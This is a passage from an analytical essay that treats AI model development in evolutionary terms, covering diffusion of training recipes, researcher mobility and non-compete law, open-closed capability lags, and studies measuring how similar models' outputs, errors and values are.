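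| February 2025 | xAI's Grok 3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet | General descriptions |
| March 2025 | Alibaba's QwQ-32B | Outline of the stages |
| March 2025 | DAPO, from ByteDance and Tsinghua | Algorithm, code and data |

QwQ-32B is the clearest case of descent in the table. As with R1, its training started from a model already trained on some examples, rewarded correct mathematics and working code, and then added a second round of reinforcement learning for general abilities. Alibaba's announcement cited R1's use of starting examples and multi-stage training. Google's model came out a month before R1's report, so it cannot descend from it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out five weeks after the report, which probably left Anthropic too little time to base the model's training on it.

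Followers may also have used less computing than the pioneer. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and speculatively guesses that o1 took ten times as many. If that is roughly right, knowing that a method works may save a lab a great deal of computing even when it has to rediscover the details.

### A design that most labs now share

Large models have also converged on an architecture called a mixture of experts. Each layer contains many separate blocks of weights, called experts, and a small network chooses a few of them for each token. This lets the model store a lot of knowledge without using all its weights for every token. DeepSeek-V3, the model family behind R1, has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion (5.5%) for any one token.

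Other developers' published specifications show the same design:

| Model | Total weights (billions) | Used for each token (billions) | Share used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral's Mixtral 8x7B (2023) | 47 | 13 | 28% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 671 | 37 | 5.5% |
| Meta's Llama 4 Maverick (2025) | 400 | 17 | 4% |
| Alibaba's largest Qwen3 (2025) | 235 | 22 | 9% |
| Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 (2025) | 1,000 | 32 | 3% |
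| OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b (2025) | 117 | 5 | 4% |

Google has also described its Gemini models as mixtures of experts since Gemini 1.5. Anthropic does not disclose its architecture, so the evidence covers most large labs but not all.

Noam Shazeer and colleagues at Google published a version of the design for language models in 2017, so later labs could read about it. Those labs also had a reason to choose it regardless of what others did, because it reduces the computation for each token. Whether labs copied it or chose it independently, a design that every lab uses adds nothing to heredity in Lewontin's comparative sense, and selection cannot act on it until some lab uses a different one.

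### Staff who change employer

Several leading labs lose a substantial share of their staff every few years. SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm that tracks careers, compared how well the main labs kept people hired between 2021 and early 2023 (dates from TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*). Two years after joining, 80% were still at Anthropic, 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. If people left at a steady rate, the labs lost between 11% and 20% of the remaining hires each year.

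Engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse, and the ratio for DeepMind was nearly eleven to one. SignalFire attributed part of the DeepMind ratio to its larger and longer-serving team, which has more people available to leave.

*Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports more recent figures from Zeki Data, a British company that used public information to track 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies. DeepMind hired about twelve such people for each one it lost in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two in the third quarter of 2026. In 2025 the ratio was 3 at Meta, 5.7 at OpenAI and 22 at Anthropic. These ratios partly reflect growth, since a lab that more than doubles its technical staff every year, as Anthropic has, will hire many people for each one it loses even if its staff are no less likely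 to leave. The destinations of people who leave are more informative about inheritance. Three competitors took 60% of those who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, with 25% going to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI.

Meta ran the best-known recruitment campaign in the summer of 2025, to staff its new Superintelligence Labs. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, often made offers in person to researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and Apple, according to OODA Loop. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) reports that several prized recruits soon left, some for OpenAI.

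Other researchers leave to start rivals. David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the game-playing system AlphaGo, founded Ineffable Intelligence in 2026 and raised $1.1 billion in its first funding round. That August, Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left with Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le to start Discovery Loop. New labs can lose their founders too. Lilian Weng, a co-founder of Thinking Machines Lab, left in July 2026, the fourth co-founder to leave within a year, and reportedly returned to OpenAI. Know-how can therefore also pass from a new lab back to the lab its founders came from, unlike inheritance in a family tree.

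Unlike copying a file, hiring takes the person away from the old employer. Colleagues who stay will know much of what the person knew, but Axios notes that research programmes depend on long-standing teams, and departures can interrupt them. A recruit may also be less useful without the old team. Groups sometimes move together, which should preserve more of their joint knowledge. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, moved from Google to Anthropic in June 2026, and two other AlphaFold researchers, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, soon followed.

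None of these figures measures how much a recruit's knowledge changes the next model. To estimate that, researchers would have to know what each person worked on and compare the recipes of the old and new employers before and after the move.

### Non-compete law and trade secrets

Many of these labs are in California, where a company generally can't stop a former employee from joining a competitor. A state law from 1872 voids non-compete agreements, with narrow exceptions such as the sale of a business. Since 2024 the state has also treated such agreements as unenforceable wherever the employee signed them.

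Ronald Gilson (1999), in *The Legal Infrastructure of High Technology Industrial Districts*, argued that California's refusal to enforce non-competes helped Silicon Valley overtake the technology companies along Route 128 near Boston. AnnaLee Saxenian had credited the Valley's culture of changing jobs and sharing ideas. Gilson replied that this culture depended on the law, since Massachusetts did enforce non-competes. Trade-secret law is a weaker restraint, because an employer has to prove that someone took or used a particular secret, whereas a non-compete forbids the new job. Each company would want to keep its own staff while hiring from others, so none would give up non-competes alone. In California none of them could enforce non-competes, and they all gained from one another's knowledge.

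Later studies support the first step of this argument, that the law affects how often people change employers. Fallick, Fleischman and Rebitzer (2006), in *Job-Hopping in Silicon Valley*, found that college-educated men in the Valley's computer industry changed employers more often than those in computer clusters outside California. Rates elsewhere in California's computer industry were similar to the Valley's, which points to state law and not just local culture. But outside the computer industry, Californians changed employers no more often than other Americans, so the law cannot be the only cause.

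Changes in the law offer a cleaner test. Marx, Strumsky and Fleming (2009) studied Michigan, which began to enforce non-competes in 1985, apparently by accident, and found that inventors there then changed employers less often. *Locked In?* (Balasubramanian et al., 2022) found that mobility rose by 11% after Hawaii banned non-competes for technology workers in 2015. Neither result shows how much knowledge the movers took with them, or whether their old and new employers became more alike.

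California's rule does not protect researchers everywhere. Fortune (2025) reported that AI companies were using strict non-competes as well as high pay to keep researchers. DeepMind is based in London, and English courts enforce non-competes they consider reasonable.

In California, companies have to rely on trade-secret law, and one prominent suit shows how difficult that is. In September 2025, Elon Musk's xAI sued OpenAI, alleging that employees who left for OpenAI had taken confidential information, including source code. Federal judge Rita Lin dismissed the first version of the suit in February 2026. She dismissed the revised version on June 15 with prejudice, meaning xAI cannot file it again (South China Morning Post, *US judge dismisses Musk’s xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026).

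Lin held that xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Xuechen Li, a former xAI engineer, to reveal secrets about the Grok chatbot, or that OpenAI's engineers knew Li might have done so. Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI* reports that the case failed mainly because xAI did not plausibly claim that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used confidential information. The decision leaves open whether former employees took anything. It suggests that a company can hire a rival's engineers and benefit from their general know-how with little legal risk, as long as it does not seek out particular secrets.

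Axios reported in August 2026 that more than 400 former Apple employees worked at OpenAI, and that Apple was suing OpenAI over the hiring process itself. Apple alleges that OpenAI used Apple's internal codenames to draw confidential information out of job candidates.

### How long rivals take to catch up

The simplest measure of how quickly capabilities spread is the lag between one model reaching a score and another matching it. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives an example from June 2026. The open model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on an index of difficult tests, the same as GPT-5.4, which had come out 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model by then scored 60, so a model that lags by a few months can still be considerably less capable.

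Epoch AI calculates lags from its Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. The table lists Epoch's estimates alongside those from *How far behind are open models?*, which used 17 tests, 8 of them private.

| Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|
| Open models behind closed ones, Epoch's estimate of October 2025 | 3 months on average |
| Open behind closed since January 2026, overall | 4 months on average |
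| Open behind closed, cyber capabilities, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Open behind closed, reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly, September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Open behind closed, public tests | 4 to 6 months |
| Open behind closed, private tests | 8 to 10 months |
| Chinese models behind American ones since 2023 | 7 months on average (range 4 to 14) |

Epoch AI found that American labs had developed every model at the frontier since 2023. Chinese models lag the frontier by longer on average than open models do, although many of the best open models are Chinese. This is partly because the Chinese average also covers earlier years.

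Lags are shorter on public tests, perhaps because developers can prepare for them. The private results, and the figures for cyber capabilities and furniture assembly from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, suggest that followers take longer to match some real abilities than the overall average implies. Nathan Lambert warns more generally in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* (2026) that a single number hides which capabilities open models have matched.

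A steady lag also puts an upper limit on the imitation rate. Let the leader gain g points a month, and let the follower close a share c of the gap G each month by copying. The gap stays constant when cG = g, so G = g/c. The follower's lag in months is the gap divided by the leader's monthly gain:

lag = G/g = 1/c

A lag of four months therefore corresponds to an imitation rate of 25% a month, and a lag of seven months to about 14%. These rates assume that the follower makes no progress of its own. If its own research provides half as many points as the leader gains, copying only has to supply the rest, and an imitation rate of 12.5% a month produces a four-month lag.

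### Why a short lag need not mean copying

The history of reasoning models suggests that followers' own research matters a great deal. DeepSeek published GRPO in February 2024, seven months before o1 appeared, and researchers had known since 2022 that language models do better when they reason step by step. Kimi k1.5 came out in the same month as R1, so neither team could have learned its method from the other's report. Yet both teams rewarded correct final answers and did not use a second model to predict rewards. Teams that start from the same literature and face the same problem can reach similar solutions independently, just as birds and bats each evolved wings.

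Epoch AI points out that even a lab that instantly understood a rival's innovation would need to train a new model, which it assumes takes three months. An average lag of four months would leave about a month to find out what the rival did. Some followers had probably begun earlier, on their own initiative or because of rumours. Reuters, for instance, had reported in July 2024 that OpenAI was working on a reasoning project called Strawberry. However, reinforcement learning on an existing base model can take less time than a new training run, so timing alone does not prove that followers worked independently.

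Shared suppliers can also keep labs close together. Many labs use the same Nvidia chips, and a new generation of chips lets several of them train larger models at about the same time. Epoch AI considers computing power the biggest factor in which companies can compete at the frontier. Labs also train on much of the same public text and try to score well on the same well-known tests. A follower may also have distilled the leader's outputs, which would shorten the lag even if the follower hadn't learned the recipe.

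Details that have no effect on performance are the best evidence of copying. The order of the units in a network is arbitrary, so Zhu and colleagues could use it to detect common descent in weights. For recipes, the equivalent would be an odd setting or an uncorrected mistake that appears in two labs' code. Rewarding correct answers is not good evidence of copying, because any competent team might think of it.

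### Secrecy as a brake

Labs have responded to copying by publishing less. OpenAI left the model's size, architecture and training method out of its 2023 report on GPT-4, citing competition as one reason. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that DeepMind had introduced stricter internal review and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI. Six months is longer than the average lag of open models, so other labs may have matched a result by other means before the paper appears.

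Secrecy now also limits what outside evaluators can publish. In November 2026 the evaluator METR, which had access to non-public information, published an assessment of how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions and list the kinds of evidence it had to leave out. The redactions are good evidence that Anthropic thinks rivals could learn from the redacted information, but they don't show how much rivals would have gained. They also prevent readers from checking how well the evidence supports the conclusions.

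Recipes should flow more easily from open labs to secretive ones than the other way, because OpenAI can read DeepSeek's publications but DeepSeek has no such access to OpenAI's unpublished methods. Epoch AI notes that the big labs still follow the academic literature for this reason.

Stricter publication rules may also drive researchers away. Tom Hurd, the founder of Zeki Data, told Nolan that DeepMind's staffing figures worsened at about the time it tightened its rules, and Zeki's researchers think the rules may have made the lab less attractive. If so, the people who left will have brought competitors some of the knowledge that DeepMind kept out of its papers. The timing is only weak evidence that the rules drove people away, because DeepMind was also moving from open-ended research towards products, and OpenAI and Anthropic could offer shares ahead of expected stock market listings.

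## Measuring how much models differ

How strongly selection can act on AI models depends on how much they vary. Models from different labs look almost interchangeable in some direct comparisons and are easy to tell apart in others, partly because researchers measured different traits.

### Choosing a trait, a population and weights

A comparison can cover at least five kinds of trait:

- Skill is how many tasks a model gets right.
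- Errors are the particular mistakes it makes. Two models with the same score may fail on different questions.
- Style includes wording, length and layout.
- Stated values show in which side an answer favours when two good aims conflict.
- Conduct under pressure is what a model does when, for example, a user keeps insisting or a rule stands in the way of finishing a task.

The choice of population can change the result just as much. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), models judged which of two answers was better. The errors of leading models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between Gemini models. The correlation between a leading model and an open-weight one was only 0.07. A sample of only leading models would therefore appear much less diverse than a mixed sample.

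Researchers also have to decide how much weight to give each model. Most studies of similarity weight every model, or every family of models, equally. This makes sense if each model counts as one individual in the population. If each running copy counts as an individual, a model with a hundred times as many copies as another should get a hundred times the weight.

### A simple index of variation

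The variance works with any of these choices, provided the trait can be expressed as a number:

V = Σ pᵢ(zᵢ − z̄)²

Here zᵢ is the trait value of model i, pᵢ is its weight, and z̄ is the weighted average of the trait values. The weights add up to 1. This variance appears in Gardner's version of the first term of the Price equation.

The invented scores below give the percentage of risky requests that four models refuse.

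| | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D | Average refusal | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate | 80% | 60% | 40% | 20% | | |
| Equal weights | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 50% | 500 |
| Weights by use | 70% | 20% | 5% | 5% | 71% | 259 |

With equal weights, the squared distances from the average are 900, 100, 100 and 900, so the variance is 500. Its square root, the standard deviation, is about 22 percentage points. Weighting by use cuts the variance almost in half because most people use Model A, although the models have not changed.

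Part of any variance is due to chance. If Model A's lab ran the same recipe again with different random numbers, the refusal rate might come out at 75% or 85%. If such repeats have a standard deviation of 5 points, chance contributes 25 of the 500. In real models, the effect of chance can be considerable. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (2025) found that models differing only in their random numbers came to agree about frequent words, but on other words they could end training further apart than they began.

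A written answer has no single score, so researchers measure the distance d between pairs of answers and average it over the population:

Q = Σ pᵢpⱼdᵢⱼ

This is Rao's quadratic entropy. If d is half the squared difference between two scores, Q equals V, so the two indices measure the same thing for numbers and for text.

### How alike open-ended answers are

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 70 models on 100 open-ended requests from real users, such as one for a metaphor about time. Each model answered each request 50 times. An embedding model then turned each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Jiang and colleagues compared these lists using the same cosine measure that Laufer and colleagues used for model labels.

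Answers from different models to the same request had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. Answers to different requests scored only 0.1 to 0.2. Some models from different companies used the same phrases. When asked to describe a line of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o both wrote "with bold, eye-catching".

Models do repeat themselves, but less than these figures suggest when compared with answers to unrelated requests. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, point out that any two sensible answers to one request share a topic, a language and a format. Using answers from 43 of the original models, they measured the similarity of pairs that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of these pairs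 scored above 0.8, compared with 61% of the pairs in Jiang and colleagues' test of repeated answers.

Schaeffer and colleagues also had a model label the ideas directly. Of the original answers about time, 90% compared it to a river. Time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tried, so this figure overstates how similar the answers are in general. A river is also a very old human metaphor for time, and without human answers for comparison, nobody can tell whether the models' answers are less varied than people's.

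Two other studies include human answers. Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, gave standard creativity tests to people and to a broad set of models. The models' answers resembled one another much more than the people's did, even after allowing for the structure of the answers. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) compared people with 23 models in 13 languages. In 285 of the 299 model-language combinations, two answers from one model were more alike than answers from two people. This result concerns repetition by one model, not similarity between models from different labs. Human baselines are also becoming harder to collect. Schaeffer and colleagues discarded a small pilot because they suspected chatbots had written most of the answers.

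A single similarity score hides which features are alike. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, compared 18 models on 25 measures. For each measure they calculated

N = (D_random − D_inter)/(D_random − D_intra)

D_intra is the average distance between two answers from one model to the same request. D_inter is the average distance when the two answers come from different models, and D_random is the average distance between answers picked at random from all models and requests. N is 1 when answers from different models are no further apart than answers from the same model, and 0 when they are as far apart as random answers.

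| Feature | Same model | Different models | Random pair | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall meaning | 0.101 | 0.176 | 0.895 | 0.91 |
| Use of lists | 0.072 | 0.161 | 0.368 | 0.70 |
| Length in characters | 486 | 1,511 | 2,296 | 0.43 |
| Matching word sequences | 0.837 | 0.939 | 0.992 | 0.34 |
| Closing phrases | 0.100 | 0.304 | 0.327 | 0.10 |

The models thus make similar points in different words, and each has its own way of ending an answer.

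Changes across generations of models also depend on the feature measured. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) compared 68 models from 12 providers, released between March 2023 and July 2026. On a test asking for unusual uses of everyday objects, the average distance in meaning between different providers' answers fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40. On Jiang and colleagues' requests, it fell only from about 0.34 to 0.32.

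Qiu and colleagues found that differences in overall meaning among five families of open-weight models fell by a similar amount, 10%, between 2024 and 2026. But differences in content, measured sentence by sentence, rose by 10%, and differences between closing phrases rose by 169%. Repeated answers from the same model became more alike on most measures. For features such as closing phrases, more of the total variation now lies between models, where selection among models could act on it. These models were fairly small and their sizes changed between releases, so the results may not hold for the largest commercial models.

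### How often models make the same mistakes

Shared correct answers are weak evidence that two models are alike, since all good models give them. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, therefore examined the multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair got wrong. On 14,042 questions with four options, pairs drawn from 71 models chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. On another 12,032 questions, most with ten options, pairs drawn from 349 models chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

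Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. Accurate models also agreed more often, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

Random choice is a low baseline, however, because models choose some wrong answers more often than others. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* notes that raw agreement depends on how strongly the wrong options attract models. Suppose a question has three wrong options, and 75% of the models that make a mistake choose the first, while 12.5% choose each of the other two. Two of these models choosing independently will agree 0.75² + 0.125² + 0.125² = 59% of the time. So an agreement rate of 60% could mean only that one wrong answer is much more popular than the others.

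Agreement over all questions, right and wrong, has another flaw, which is that it rises automatically with accuracy. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on about 81% of questions. If each is right half the time, both will be right on only 25%. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with an index called chance adjusted probabilistic agreement, or CAPA:

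κ = (c_obs − c_exp)/(1 − c_exp)

To find c_obs, the observed agreement, multiply the probabilities that the two models give to each option, add up the products for each question, and average over the questions. The agreement expected from unrelated models with the same accuracy is c_exp. If every question has k options, it is

c_exp = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)/(k − 1)

where a₁ and a₂ are the average probabilities that the two models give to the correct option. A κ of 0 means that the models agree no more than unrelated models would, and a κ of 1 means that they agree completely.

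In the following example with four options, each model puts all its probability on one option, so a is simply its accuracy.

| Pair | Accuracy of each model | Observed agreement | Expected agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong models | 90% | 88% | 81.3% | 0.36 |
| Weak models | 50% | 60% | 33.3% | 0.40 |

Raw agreement makes the strong pair look much more alike. After the adjustment, the weak pair is slightly more alike.

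Goel and colleagues applied CAPA to 130 models. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in the same group. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes, and the difficulty of the questions explained little of the trend. But CAPA assumes that unrelated models spread their errors evenly over the wrong options, so a tempting wrong option can still inflate it. Questions with a mistaken official answer would also inflate it, because the best models would all give the correct answer and be marked wrong.

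Later studies also found shared errors among leading models. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini forecast the outcomes of 568 questions, and their errors correlated at 0.77 on average. Earlier research on human forecasters typically found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3.

An average over pairs of models can also understate how often all the models fail together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) tested 15 leading models on 480 questions and found that all 15 failed on 3.3% of them. A standard statistical model based on the average pairwise correlation of 0.46 predicted 0.1%. The gap remained when the sample included only one model per provider. Models from every lab seem to fail on the same small set of questions.

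One or two odd models can distort such results. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) looked for patterns in the errors of 24 models. Apart from general skill, the largest pattern was a preference for certain answer letters, and it depended on a single small Llama model. Rotating the order of the options reveals such preferences, which have nothing to do with shared knowledge.

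### Where models still differ

Models with similar overall ability can have different strengths. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) compared errors on 62 tasks. Several leading models did well and badly on almost the same tasks, with an average correlation of 0.90. Claude and Gemini, the two best performers, correlated at only 0.12 with each other and less than 0.20 with the rest. In the forecasting study, however, errors by versions of Claude and Gemini correlated at 0.74. Similarity on one kind of task is therefore a poor guide to similarity on another, even for the same two companies.

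Classifiers can easily recognise a model by its writing style. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained one on answers from ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek. It identified the source of new answers 97.1% of the time, where guessing would give 20%. Separate classifiers still reached 88.9% when the researchers shuffled the words and 91.8% when another model translated the answers into Chinese. The models therefore differ in more than word order and favourite English phrases.

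High accuracy shows that the differences are consistent, but they may still be small. If one model always refused 50.1% of requests and another always refused 50.2%, a large enough sample would reliably distinguish them, even though the variance between them would be tiny. Sun and colleagues' result is therefore compatible with the high similarity scores in *Artificial Hivemind*.

*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of models' values. The researchers started with 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations and generated more than 300,000 requests that set two values against each other. In one request, a user wants an exciting story about teenagers shoplifting, with no moral lesson. Twelve models answered each request: five from Anthropic, five from OpenAI, Gemini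 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.

Another model scored every answer from 0 (strongly opposes the value) to 6 (strongly favours it). The team measured disagreement as the standard deviation of the twelve scores, using whichever of the two values divided the models more. They counted 1.5 or more as high, which is the level reached if six models score 2 and six score 5. More than 70,000 requests produced substantial disagreement across most of the models.

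Many of the differences were between companies. Claude models more often expressed ethical responsibility, OpenAI's models efficiency, and Gemini and Grok emotional depth. Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied less than 10% of the time on the requests that divided the models. OpenAI's o3 often refused outright, while Claude models tended to explain their refusals. But the study included only one model each from Google and xAI, so it cannot show whether those models' traits are common to their company's models. Models from the same company could also differ sharply, as o3 and the smaller o4-mini did on about 22,000 requests.

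Smaller studies also found differences. *VALUEFLOW* (2026) measured how often models refused while being steered towards or away from particular values. Claude 4 and OpenAI's gpt-oss refused comparatively often, while Grok 4 had one of the lowest refusal rates. In *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026), thirteen models judged personal disputes described by a writer asking whether they were at fault. In English, the models blamed the writer in 27.5% to 54.9% of cases, compared with 53.6% for people.

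Weighted equally, those thirteen blame rates have a variance of about 67, or a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points. When the researchers changed the language of the dispute or of the model's reasoning, models changed between 16% and 37% of their verdicts, so a ranking of labs by severity in English might not hold in Chinese.

### Whether skills have converged more than values

These results fit the idea that labs' models have become more alike in skill than in values and conduct. Trailing labs match the leaders' test scores within months, and more accurate models make more similar mistakes. Yet models resolve dilemmas differently and refuse different requests. A plausible reason is that every lab wants its models to write working code, but labs publish different rules about what their models should refuse.

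The evidence for the contrast is still weak. Test questions usually have one correct answer, which makes all good models' answers more alike, whereas Zhang and colleagues designed their requests to bring out differences between models. The measures also have different scales, so a standard deviation of 8 points in blame can't be compared with a correlation of 0.42 in errors. And the models with the most similar errors still have uneven skills.

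A fair comparison would give the same models a random sample of ordinary requests and measure several traits at once. Dividing each trait's variance between labs by its variance across repeated training runs of one recipe would then put the traits on a common scale. Behavior under pressure would need separate tests, because the studies above mostly examined single answers, and a model that states a value in conversation may not act on it during a long task.

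### Four causes of likeness and Galton's problem

Models can resemble each other for several reasons, and anthropologists face the same difficulty with human customs. In 1889 Francis Galton noted that societies are not independent cases when they share a history or have exchanged customs. *Challenges of sampling and how phylogenetic comparative methods help* (2022) describes how this difficulty, known as Galton's problem, also arises in biology and linguistics. If 20 societies share a custom and 15 inherited it from one ancestral society, the 20 provide at most six independent cases.

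The 349 models in Kim and colleagues' larger set have the same problem, since many open models are derived from a few base models. Their agreement is not proof that 349 developers made the same mistakes independently. Similarity between two models has four possible causes, and each should leave different evidence.

| Cause | How it arises | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Common descent | Both models started from the same weights | Tests of the weights find a relationship, and the likeness includes details that serve no purpose |
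| Copying | One lab used the other's outputs or recipe | The likeness appears after the other model's release and includes its particular quirks |
| Shared training data | Both models learned from the same text | Base models already show the likeness, and it weakens when researchers train them on different text |
| Separate adaptation | Both labs responded to the same demands | The likeness persists without shared text or contact, but only in traits that users or tests reward |

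Linguists deal with Galton's problem by grouping languages into families or by using a family tree in the statistical analysis. *Computational Typology* (2025) points out that these trees are based on words with a common ancestor, which exist only within a family, so the trees cannot be used to compare different families. Ancestry tests on model weights have a similar limit, because two separately trained base models have no common ancestor.

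The simplest correction is to compare only models from different companies. Goel and colleagues did this, and the study of 15 leading models included a version with one model per provider. Shared errors remained in both, so common descent is unlikely to explain all of them. It probably explains some cases, including a few between models from different companies. Kim and colleagues found that Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 chose the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. They knew of no public connection between the models, but training on the same web pages could hardly produce so close a match.

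The best evidence of copying comes from controlled training. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned two base models, Llama and Gemma, on the same conversations written by ChatGPT. A classifier's accuracy at telling the two apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, where guessing gives 50%. They also fine-tuned two copies of one Qwen base model, one on answers from Llama and the other on answers from Gemma. A classifier could tell these copies apart 98.9% of the time. In both experiments, a model's style depended more on which model wrote its fine-tuning data than on its base model.

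This shows that copying can make models alike, but not how much of the similarity between rival labs' models comes from copying. In another test, Sun and colleagues trained the classifier without Grok and then gave it Grok's answers. It attributed 82.8% of them to ChatGPT. Grok may have learned from ChatGPT's text, or ChatGPT may have the most typical style among the models the classifier could choose from.

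*Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026) provides evidence about shared training data by investigating when models acquire their favourite metaphors. The researchers fine-tuned a Llama base model on ordinary instructions and 30 metaphors on unrelated topics, which taught it the format. The model then favoured particular images for four of the five topics they tested. None of those images had appeared in the fine-tuning examples, so the model must have favoured them before fine-tuning.

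Next they added one metaphor for each topic. When the model already preferred that metaphor, its frequency rose to between 48% and 92%. The model learned a strange metaphor, such as time as a sandwich, only after five to seven repetitions. Fine-tuning therefore strengthened existing preferences much more easily than it created new ones.

If rival labs' base models acquire the same preferences from the same web pages, their answers will be alike even if no lab copies another's outputs. But a lab that distils a rival's model collects far more than seven examples, so the experiment does not rule out copying. Finding a preference in the base model does not rule it out either, because recent web pages contain a lot of chatbot text. Fortier and colleagues found that an image's frequency in the training text did not by itself predict which image a model would prefer.

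*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) tested whether small models arrange true and false statements internally in the same way because some of them learned from larger teacher models. Two models trained from scratch without a teacher fitted the shared arrangement better than two Llama models that had one, so the explanation failed.

Architecture alone can also make models look alike. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared the internal activity of 14 models and found an average similarity of 0.61 after training. Untrained versions with random weights scored 0.86. Without this baseline, researchers may attribute similarity to shared learning when it was present before training.

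Shared data and separate adaptation are the hardest causes to distinguish, because labs train on overlapping text and also compete for the same users. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) tried to reduce the overlap in data by comparing language models with models trained on images. Some shared structure remained, but the paper does not establish how much of it comes from overlapping data and how much from the world the data describe.

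An experiment could separate the causes of similarity in stages. Researchers would first train several base models from scratch on texts that do not overlap and that people wrote before chatbots existed. If these models were more alike than untrained models are, the extra similarity would have to come from similar demands or from regularities in the world. The researchers would then repeat the training with shared text, and finally add answers from one of the models. The increase in similarity at each stage would measure one cause. This is affordable for small models, though the proportions due to each cause might differ in large ones.

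The cause of a similarity between models affects how long it will last. Labs could reduce similarity caused by copying by keeping their outputs and training recipes from rivals, but that would not reduce similarity caused by training on the same web pages or serving the same customers.

### Which differences selection can use

A difference between models is raw material for selection only if later models inherit it and it affects how many descendants a model leaves. The most common mistake in judging variation is to count differences that don't meet both conditions.

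Many of the differences above may fail one of these requirements. Closing phrases vary a lot between models and pass easily to a student model through its training text, but few customers are likely to choose a model for them. Differences that arise by accident in a single training run disappear when the lab repeats the training. Zhang and colleagues attribute Claude 4 Opus's high refusal rate on biology to a classifier, a separate safeguard that screens conversations. Users notice such refusals, but a model that inherited only the weights would not inherit the classifier.

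The refusal rates of the four invented models have a variance of 500. Suppose 100 of this comes from accidents of training, 200 from separate filters that later models do not receive, and the remaining 200 from inherited differences. Suppose also that each additional percentage point of refusal raises a model's number of descendants by 0.2% of the average. Selection would then raise the average refusal rate by 0.002 × 200 = 0.4 points per generation. Using the whole variance would overestimate the increase as 0.002 × 500 = 1 point.

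## Calculating what copying does to variation

Copying changes the variance, which was fixed in the refusal calculation. Suppose each of the four labs closed half of its gap to the average before customers chose between the models. The inherited variance would fall from 200 to 50, and selection would raise average refusal by 0.1 points per generation instead of 0.4. How much variation copying removes depends on how fast labs copy, whom they copy, and whether they adopt a trait fully or only partly. Biologists had to address the difference between whole and partial inheritance in the 1860s, when an engineer used it to argue against Darwin.

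### Jenkin's objection to Darwin

Fleeming Jenkin accepted that selection could improve traits in which every individual varies, such as the length of a hare's legs, but he had doubts about rare novelties. In *The Origin of Species*, his June 1867 review of Darwin's book, he asked what would become of a single animal born with a useful peculiarity. He assumed that its offspring would fall midway between the unusual parent and the ordinary one, an idea biologists now call blending inheritance.

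In Jenkin's example, a million animals are born and ten thousand survive to breed, so an ordinary animal has a 1% chance of surviving, while the unusual animal has a 2% chance. If it survives, it has 100 offspring, each with half its advantage and so a 1.5% chance, and one or two of them survive. Their young have a 1.25% chance and the next generation 1.125%, so the advantage is soon too small to notice.

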